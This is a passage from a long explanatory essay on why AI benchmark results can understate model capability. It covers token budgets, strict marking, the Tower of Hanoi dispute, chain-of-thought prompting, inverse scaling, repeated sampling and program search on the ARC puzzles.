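On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the best one when models had oracle feedback, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Feedback made less difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose by 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without it. It had no significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

Oracle feedback may inflate the result, because most users can't supply it. A model that learns whether each answer is right can keep trying until one is, without having to judge its own work. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have guessed each option until it found the right one. The runs without feedback also overstate performance slightly, because they credit the best submission. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores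 on most benchmarks, though the budget curves kept their general pattern.

The objection is weaker for software and hacking, because a programmer can run the code and an attacker can usually tell whether the attack worked. For expert questions with no answer key available, the gain without feedback is the better guide to ordinary use.

### Long tasks run out of budget first

AISI found in tests on METR's software tasks and its own security tasks that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. For the best models on AISI's security tasks, the 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

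Some of that growth reflects larger jobs needing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same job, and suggests comparing the model's cost with what a human would charge. In AISI's figures, the budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so the cap rose from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens per hour of horizon. On this rough measure, most of the longer horizon came from allowing enough tokens for longer tasks, but the tokens allowed per hour of work also nearly tripled. Both horizons describe what the models could do, under different token budgets.

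Small token budgets became a serious problem only recently. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, reports that models from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators therefore have to recheck whether the cap is high enough for each new generation of models.

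A single rerun is affordable. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total grows with the number of tasks and repeats. Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying results, but finding a capability ceiling requires a larger one, because the hardest tasks may be solved only at budgets where each success is expensive.

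### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Token limits, impossible tasks and strict marking all came up in a dispute that began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that grow harder in regular steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too.

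The Apple team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Near the size at which they failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had most of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

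Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test. Listing Tower of Hanoi moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for 12 disks but not 13. Some models cut their lists short with a note that the pattern continued and the full answer would be too long. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead of the moves themselves, several models solved the 15-disk puzzle with high accuracy, though in too few trials to give a reliable rate.

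The complaint about impossible puzzles is right. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The complaint about output length is much weaker. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the allowance, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen attributes this to the models ending their lists of moves early. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting a list short doesn't explain a wrong move near its beginning.

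Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) replicated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, with mixed results. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving pieces back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model could handle 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Size was therefore a poor measure of difficulty on that puzzle, and the reported collapse with larger groups was an artefact of the test.

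A narrower finding survived, which is that reasoning models from mid-2025 made mistakes when they carried out long procedures unaided, even procedures they could describe correctly. Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and again describes a sharp collapse in performance. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models also failed on problems that needed many dependent steps, but letting them write and run code removed much of the difficulty.

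Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools to study reasoning rather than the ability to get an answer. That is a fair aim, but it limits the conclusion to models working without tools. Even when models worked only in text, the plateau depended on the method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke the Tower of Hanoi into single moves. For each move, it sampled several answers, discarded suspicious ones, and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. This method solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

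### Marks that hide progress

Shojaee and colleagues counted a Tower of Hanoi solution as correct only if every move was valid and the disks ended in the right place. Such all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in larger models.

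If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. The eight-disk puzzle has 255 steps.

| Accuracy per move | Chance of solving eight disks |
|---|---|
| 96% | 0.003% |
| 98% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.5% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 77% |

Going from 96% to 98% halves the error rate, but a test with 25 attempts per puzzle, as in the Apple study, would most likely record zero both times. The same relation shows how long a task the model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

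H = ln s / ln p

At a success rate of s = 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on short questions can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the model never corrects itself, but the paper's experiments show that accuracy per step does not stay constant in long tasks.

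An accumulation of small errors may explain the Hanoi collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many of the solution's first moves it asked for. Accuracy fell as expected if small random errors were accumulating, and the paper concludes that reasoning had not failed. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its word choice. This shows that random word choice was not the main cause, but a model can make small calculation errors without it.

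Accumulated errors probably explain only part of the drop, though. If the first mistake with eight disks comes around move 40, accuracy per move is roughly 97.5%, and at that rate a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. So the model seems to have become less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew, in addition to having more moves to make, and strict marking then exaggerated the drop.

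Wrong answer keys produce a different kind of plateau. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 95%, and no later model can score higher by answering correctly. The River Crossing puzzles were an extreme case because they were impossible with six or more pairs, so the highest possible score at those sizes was zero. CORE-Bench was a milder case, in which marking errors lowered Opus 4.5's score by 17 points.

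Correct scores near the top of a scale can still reveal little about which model is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) therefore examines how models solve the easy questions. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well 16 models would do on harder questions. Their squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that every new model matched the previous half-year's average. However, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method is least dependable when a new training technique arrives.

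### How often published tests have these faults

Gringras and Salahshoor looked for three weaknesses in the papers they audited. They counted a model as too old if it trailed the best available by at least 12 points, or about one generation, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They counted elicitation as weak if the paper used a bare prompt even though a scaffold existed for that family of models, or if it did not say whether reasoning or tools were on. They counted a conclusion as too broad if it was about AI in general and the paper had no human comparison.

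Among papers in fields where readers would expect a human comparison, 790 of 8,921 (8.9%) had all three weaknesses. The share is 36.8% if either a generic conclusion or a missing comparison is enough to count as too broad. The gap between the tested model and the best available one grew by about 4 index points a year. Of the 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, if an unspecified "ChatGPT" means that model, as the audit assumed.

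These figures cover all evaluation papers, including those with favourable results, so they do not show what share of "AI cannot do this" claims rest on poor tests. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether negative conclusions were associated with older models and found no significant link. Their measure of weak elicitation treats a paper that used tools without reporting it the same as one that did not use them, so weak elicitation in their sense does not always mean a weak test. Among the papers they could read in full, only 5.6% of those on models able to use tools disclosed whether the model had access to them.

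AI developers and leaderboards also often don't report the limits they set on test runs. Of the 61 published sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed for the benchmarks in their study, 69% gave no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cap on turns. When a source omits these limits, readers can't tell whether a low score came from the model's ability or from the test stopping it too soon.

### Signs of each fault

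Most of these faults leave traces in the run logs or in the scores for individual tasks. A trace is a reason to rerun the test, but it does not prove that the model could do better. For example, a model may use up its whole budget because the budget was too small or because it was going in circles.

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, turn or time limit too low | Many failed runs end at the limit, and the longest tasks fail most | Double the limit and rerun the failures |
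| Stopping rule too strict | Runs end on repeated answers with most of the budget unspent | Relax the rule, or start fresh attempts |
| Answer too long to write out | The model abbreviates, or a full answer would exceed the output limit | Work out the length of a full answer, then ask for a program or for one part at a time |
| Impossible task or wrong key | Every model fails the same items, or strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer | Have an expert or a separate program solve those items |
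| All-or-nothing marking | Scores stay near zero while the first mistake comes later and later | Record the position of the first mistake, or give partial credit |
| Scores near the top | The best models differ by less than the noise, and only a few items remain unsolved | Check those items, then add harder ones |

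## Written reasoning and the arithmetic tasks that stayed flat

Even when a test is sound, a curve can be flat because of how the evaluator has the model answer. In 2021 two research teams plotted scores on mathematics problems against model size and found that scores rose only slowly as models got bigger. Each team calculated how big a model would have to be to reach a respectable score, and both sizes were far beyond what anyone could build. Within about two years much smaller models had reached both scores, partly because they wrote out their working before answering.

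### Two straight lines drawn in 2021

The MATH benchmark has 12,500 competition problems, of which 5,000 are for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had each one give its final answer immediately. The scores were 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters, 6.2% with 0.3 billion, 6.4% with 0.7 billion and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. They then assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. They do not print the calculation, but the smallest and largest models reproduce it:

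slope = (6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28 points per tenfold increase

increases needed = (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26

size = 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

The 40% target was the score of a computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics and tried 20 of the problems. The data cover a little over one tenfold increase in model size, and the line extends through another 26 tenfold increases.

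Sampling noise alone makes the exponent nearly meaningless. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of the 1.5-point rise is about 0.5 points if the two scores are treated as independent samples. Applying the same formula to the 95% interval for the rise gives estimates from about 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters. A model of any size in that range is impractical, so the conclusion that scale alone would not be enough was much better supported than the estimate itself.

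GSM8K, from OpenAI, is an easier set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters on the full training set and plotted the scores against model size. Again assuming a log-linear trend, they estimated that a score of 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times the size of their largest model, though they called this extrapolation naive. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, so the estimate implies a gain of roughly 9.5 points per tenfold increase in size, a much steeper trend than the one for MATH.

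Both teams used the extrapolation to argue for new methods, not to announce a limit on AI, and each had already found such a method. Quoting the exponents as forecasts leaves those methods out. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a large set of practice exercises, and pretraining on it let a 0.1-billion-parameter model match one 130 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions, which helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in size.

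When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted the 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a full solution before its answer, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake led to errors in everything the model wrote after it, and suggested that written solutions might help once models made fewer mistakes.

### One problem answered two ways

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the text that comes before the question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

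Evaluators usually put a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example gives the question and then only the answer, 11. The cafeteria question follows. A language model continues the pattern in its prompt, so it answers at once, in this case with 27.

For the chain-of-thought version, the evaluator adds Roger's working to the example: he starts with 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The cafeteria question stays the same. The model now follows the example's pattern and writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. The evaluator scores only the final number.

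For most of the arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples and changed none of the model's parameters. They tried this on PaLM, a Google model that came in three sizes, with these results on GSM8K:

| PaLM model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion parameters | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |

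From the smallest model to the largest, scores rose by about 7 points per tenfold increase in size when models answered immediately, and by about 29 when they wrote out their reasoning first. Written reasoning therefore changed the slope as well as the level, and a line fitted to the immediate-answer scores does not predict the scores with written reasoning.

Written reasoning did not help at 8 billion parameters. The drop of 0.8 points is within the noise, but Wei and colleagues tested seven models below 10 billion parameters, from three families, and written reasoning lowered the GSM8K score of every one. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. A team that tried the technique on a small model first, as most teams would, could reasonably have abandoned it.

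The accumulation of small errors, as in the Tower of Hanoi, explains much of this. If every problem had four equally hard steps, PaLM's scores with written reasoning would correspond to an accuracy per step of about 45% for the smallest model, 74% for the middle one and 87% for the largest. The smallest model would have needed about 47% to match its score when answering immediately. Steady improvement on single steps is enough to turn a technique that slightly lowers scores into one that triples them. These percentages are only illustrative, because real problems vary in length and models sometimes guess.

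One problem that Wei and colleagues examined was how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. Both models wrote out their steps, but the 62-billion-parameter model set up the problem incorrectly, multiplying 4 by 6 to get 24. The largest model first converted the length to 48 inches and got the correct answer, 8.

Small models could use written steps, however, if they were fine-tuned to do so. Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on thousands of written solutions, and it scored 20.6% when it wrote its steps but only 5.2% when they trained it to answer immediately. Eight examples in a prompt were too few for a model of that size, but a training set was enough. Written reasoning also sometimes helped small models on easier problems. On MultiArith, a set of simpler multi-step problems, it raised the score of PaLM's smallest model from 4.2% to 15.8%,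 although LaMDA and GPT-3 models of similar size got worse. A trial on a small model is therefore more informative if it includes easy tasks and a little fine-tuning.

The wording of the examples matters too. Three people independently wrote the reasoning for the same examples, and the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K depending on whose version it saw. All three scores were higher than the 6.5% it got when answering immediately. On a task about tracking coin flips, scores varied much more, from 71.4% to 99.6%. Two members of the team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model do it perfectly. Without the third person's attempt, the paper's evidence would have suggested that the task was beyond the model.

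### Minerva, and what each technique added

The MATH extrapolation held for 15 months. In June 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al.) presented Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics. The 540-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% on MATH.

Three techniques contributed to that score. The models wrote out their solutions, following worked examples in the prompt. Google had also continued PaLM's training on a 38.5-billion-token collection of web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Finally, Google chose the answer to each MATH problem by majority vote over 64 solutions. Voting works because wrong solutions are spread over many answers, while correct ones all reach the same answer.

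The table shows the largest model's scores as techniques were added one at a time. The first GSM8K score comes from Wei and colleagues, and the others from Lewkowycz and colleagues.

| Technique | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, immediate answer | 17.9% | – |
| PaLM, written reasoning | 56.5% | 8.8% |
| With extra mathematical training | 58.8% | 33.6% |
| With majority voting | 78.5% | 50.3% |

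Scores on the two benchmarks rose for different reasons. On GSM8K, writing out the steps added nearly 39 points, while the mathematical training added only 2. On MATH, PaLM scored just 8.8% even when it wrote out its solutions, slightly above GPT-2's 6.9%. The mathematical training then added 25 points, and voting added another 17. The school word problems in GSM8K need little knowledge beyond arithmetic, which PaLM already had, whereas the competition problems in MATH need methods it had rarely seen.

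Both of Minerva's gains on MATH probably depended on written reasoning. The extra training taught the model to continue mathematical text, which consists largely of worked steps, and each of the 64 votes came from a separate written solution. The comparison doesn't measure how much the written reasoning contributed, because it includes no version of Minerva that answers immediately.

Larger models still scored higher after the technique changed. Minerva's single-answer scores were 14.1% with 8 billion parameters, 27.6% with 62 billion and 33.6% with 540 billion, a gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase in size instead of 1.3. The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM. With voting, the 62-billion-parameter model reached 43.4%, passing the 40% mark with about a trillion trillion times fewer parameters than the extrapolation required.

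Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter model's votes agreed most, searched the training web pages for them, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. When they inspected the 62-billion-parameter model's work by hand, they found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of its correct answers overall and about 30% at the hardest level. Discounting 8% of the correct answers in the headline score still leaves a score of about 46%.

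Forecasters had not expected this either. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) describes predictions that his project commissioned in 2021, including one for MATH. *AI's bewildering rate of change*, a short web article, gives the forecast for 2022 as 12.7% and puts later models above 90%. In his own review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports that the true results were far into the right tail of the predicted distributions, and that he and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress.

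The forecasters must have expected better methods or data to contribute something, because at 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, even the 12.7% they forecast would have required a model with more than 10¹³ parameters. They allowed for a modest improvement, but three techniques emerged whose effects built on one another.

GSM8K's 80% mark took a little longer to reach. Minerva fell just short at 78.5%, and then *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, almost eight million times fewer than the 10¹⁶ the extrapolation had called for. The model was trained on word problems and Python solutions generated by GPT-3.5, a much larger model. Fine-tuning on this set raised the score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a separate verifier to judge the solutions raised it to 81.5%. Some of the small model's skill therefore came from GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 also had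 far fewer than 10¹⁶ parameters.

### Tasks chosen because models failed them

Arithmetic might have been a special case. BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 language tasks, offered a broader test. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of BIG-Bench tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the creators of BIG-Bench Hard removed tasks without a human baseline or a simple marking rule, then kept only those on which no reported model had beaten the average rater. That left 23 tasks, and the selection guaranteed that models started out beating the average rater on none of them.

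When tasks are chosen for their low scores, some of those scores will be low because of bad luck or a poor prompt, and would rise on a second attempt without any new technique. A fair test therefore compares results with and without written reasoning on the same model under the same conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and written reasoning gave the higher average across the 23 tasks. Most of the gain came from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. On tasks that were mainly about language, scores improved only modestly and sometimes fell, so written reasoning had not overturned all 23 plateaus.

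The tasks were also easier than they looked. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a replacement meant to challenge current models, notes that most of the original problems take only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In one task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever there are three line commands.

On other tasks, performance fell as models got larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for examples of such tasks and gave awards to 11. In one, the model has to alternate two symbols but end the sequence unpredictably. Larger models were more likely to continue the pattern. Anyone extrapolating from these results would have predicted that even larger models would do worse still.

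Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. With the prompts unchanged, only four of the 11 tasks still got worse with size. Performance on six others fell at first but rose again at the largest size, and performance on one improved throughout. On the four that got worse, adding one solved example to the prompt made the curve flat or U-shaped.

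They then added written reasoning to the example. Performance now improved steadily with model size on four tasks, including the one with the alternating symbols. On a fifth, which tests a basic rule of logic, models of every size scored almost perfectly. One of the four is a weak case, since its curve slopes upwards mainly because the small models did worse than before. The scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of fixed options to reading a written answer, which may explain some of the difference.

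The paper's suggested explanation is that each task contains an easier task that can distract the model. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier task instead of the intended one, and large models can ignore the distraction. The paper doesn't test this directly. If this is right, falling performance can be a sign that models are gaining an ability but applying it to the wrong task, and a prompt that directs them to the right one may reverse the trend.

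### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model produces each token with a forward pass, which runs the text once through a fixed stack of layers. PaLM's largest version has 118 layers. If it answers immediately with a single token, the longest possible chain of calculations between the question and the answer is 118 layers, however hard the problem is. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later calculations can build on earlier results. If the model writes 50 tokens of working before answering, the longest possible chain is about 6,000 layers.

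In the cafeteria problem, once the model has written that 3 apples are left, it only has to read the 3 and add 6. Without that written step, it would have to work out the first result, hold it internally and use it again, all within one pass.

If this account is right, extra tokens should help only if they carry intermediate results and come before the answer. In the chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues tested both conditions on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, using GSM8K and a simple task in which the model joins the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn".

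| What the model writes | GSM8K | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| The answer, then the steps | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | – |
| The steps, then the answer | 14.3% | 77.5% |

The dots gave the model more computation but no benefit, so Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. That fits the account above, because a dot is the same regardless of what the model has worked out so far. The model can run more calculations in parallel as it processes the dots, but it cannot use them to feed a result back into its first layer. A model trained to use dots might do better, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

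Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit of written steps wasn't just that the examples cued relevant facts. The failure of bare equations suggests that writing in words also helps the model turn the story into arithmetic, which is often the hard part of a GSM8K problem. A model that writes only the equation has to do this in one step. On a set of simpler problems, where the equation is easy to read off the question, equations alone raised LaMDA's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half of the gain from full written steps.

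### Examples with broken logic

Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex did nearly as well on average on BIG-Bench Hard with nonsensical worked examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered immediately. This seems to count against all this written reasoning being what helped. They took the three worked examples in each task's prompt and rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer made sense, but left the final answers correct. In one example, two negatives in a logical expression reduced to one because English does not permit multiple negatives. At least three of the original prompts also contained mistakes, including one in which −61 times −3 was given as 123.

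The examples probably weren't teaching the model how to reason, at least for these tasks, because invalid examples should then have taught it badly. But the result doesn't rule out sequential computation as an explanation, because that depends on what the model writes, and Schaeffer and colleagues corrupted only the examples in the prompt. An invalid example still shows the model that it should write several steps, on the right subject, before it answers. Codex could then fill in those steps with abilities it had acquired in training.

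Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct GSM8K solutions and found valid reasoning in all but two. They also read 50 wrong solutions and found that 46% had only a small error, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. This suggests that the written steps usually contributed to the answer, though reading them cannot prove it. A stronger test would be to change a number halfway through the model's working and check whether the answer changed with it.

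The result with invalid examples comes from a single model, Codex, and the average hides large differences between tasks, as each kind of prompt scored higher on some of them. It still strengthens the case that the earlier scores were too low. Three nonsensical examples cannot have taught Codex to do the tasks, so the model must already have been capable of much of what it then did.

### What models can do without writing anything

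Reasoning models are now standard, so it is unusual for a model to answer immediately. Researchers still measure how well models perform without written reasoning, mainly because nobody can monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-workers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning before their answers. They estimated the models' time horizons using METR's method.

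GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. A second measure of difficulty, the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve the same question, gave a similar doubling time of 437 days. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 reasoning tokens.

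These figures are rough. Many questions had no human times, so Claude Opus 4.7 estimated them, and some questions test recall more than reasoning. Models trained to reason may also do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, so Ward and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound.

Even so, horizons are far longer in ordinary use. METR measured 11 to 12 hours for leading models of 2026 that could reason in writing and use tools, more than 200 times the horizon for immediate answers. Written reasoning explains only part of that gap, because the tasks were different and the tools also helped. The trends are easier to compare. Ward and colleagues put the doubling time with written reasoning at 182 days on software tasks, about half of what they found without it, and say that the two trends separated after GPT-4. If both rates continued, the ratio between the horizons would double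 about once a year, and a test that allows only immediate answers would understate the abilities of each new generation of models by more than the last.

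## Repeated attempts, search and the ARC puzzles

Written reasoning gives a model more steps within one answer. An evaluator can also let the model try the same question many times and keep the best result. This technique was part of the first method to get a language model to about 50% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which such models had scored close to zero for four years.

### What more attempts can do

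If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of a success and 100 attempts give 87%.

Whole benchmarks improve more slowly than this, because p differs from task to task. Suppose every task in benchmark A has p = 2%. Benchmark B has the same average, but a fifth of its tasks have p = 9%, a fifth have 0.9%, and so on down to 0.0009%.

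| Attempts per task | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 74% |

On benchmark B, the score rises by about 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts. If the model had no chance of solving some tasks (p = 0), the curve would level off below 100%. But failures alone can't establish that p is zero. After 100 failed attempts at a task, a p of up to about 3% is still consistent with the results.

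Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the software repairs described earlier. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved nearly 99% of them, so the issues must have varied enormously in difficulty. On average, the model gained about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, and Brown and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved often grew in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

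That 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 repairs passes the project's tests. A developer without those tests would have 250 candidate repairs and no sure way to choose among them. A high pass@k is useful in practice only if somebody can recognise a right answer. On some tests it means almost nothing, because random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@10 of 94%.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is also the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. Its pass@100 is above 99%, yet the wrong answer will usually win the vote, and more votes make this more likely.

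### Four years near zero

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to slide each object down until it hits something. The solver gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output, with every cell correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers is little help.

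According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in early 2024, after four years in which developers trained far larger models. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, records a best score of 30% in the 2023 competition, on puzzles the organisers kept private.

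Chollet took the flat curve as a sign that the approach was limited. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) quotes his reasons from interviews that year. Chollet argued that the failures could not be due to complexity or a lack of knowledge, because the puzzles are simple, need very little knowledge and can be solved by children. He thought ARC was different because it resisted memorisation. He concluded that language models rely on patterns stored during training and do not work out a new procedure for a new task, because they are "basically frozen at inference time" (while they are answering).

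### Program search with GPT-4o

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about six days on the puzzles in June 2024. He asked GPT-4o to reason about the rule and write a Python program that applied it, instead of asking for the output grid directly, and he repeated this about 5,000 times per puzzle. He then ran every program on the example pairs, where the right outputs were known.

Greenblatt then gave GPT-4o the 12 programs that came closest, along with their actual outputs, and the model made about 3,000 attempts to repair them. From the programs that got all the examples right, he submitted the three most common outputs for the new grid, as the original rules allowed.

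Every solver can see the example pairs, so it can check a candidate program against them without an oracle. The check is imperfect because a program can fit three examples and still get the fourth grid wrong.

Greenblatt reports how the score on 100 of the public test puzzles grew:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
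| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts, then repairs | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. At that rate, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs to reach 50% without repairs, and the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million. Better prompts and one round of repairs therefore raised the score as much as generating more than 180 times as many programs would have.

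The prompts included written reasoning from the start, but that alone could not have overcome this plateau. Extrapolating the same trend back from 1,024 programs to eight gives a score of only about 9%. On GSM8K, by contrast, eight worked examples of reasoning had tripled the largest model's score. If a team had tried the same technique on ARC, seen little change and concluded that models could not do the puzzles, it would have been generalising from the failure of one technique.

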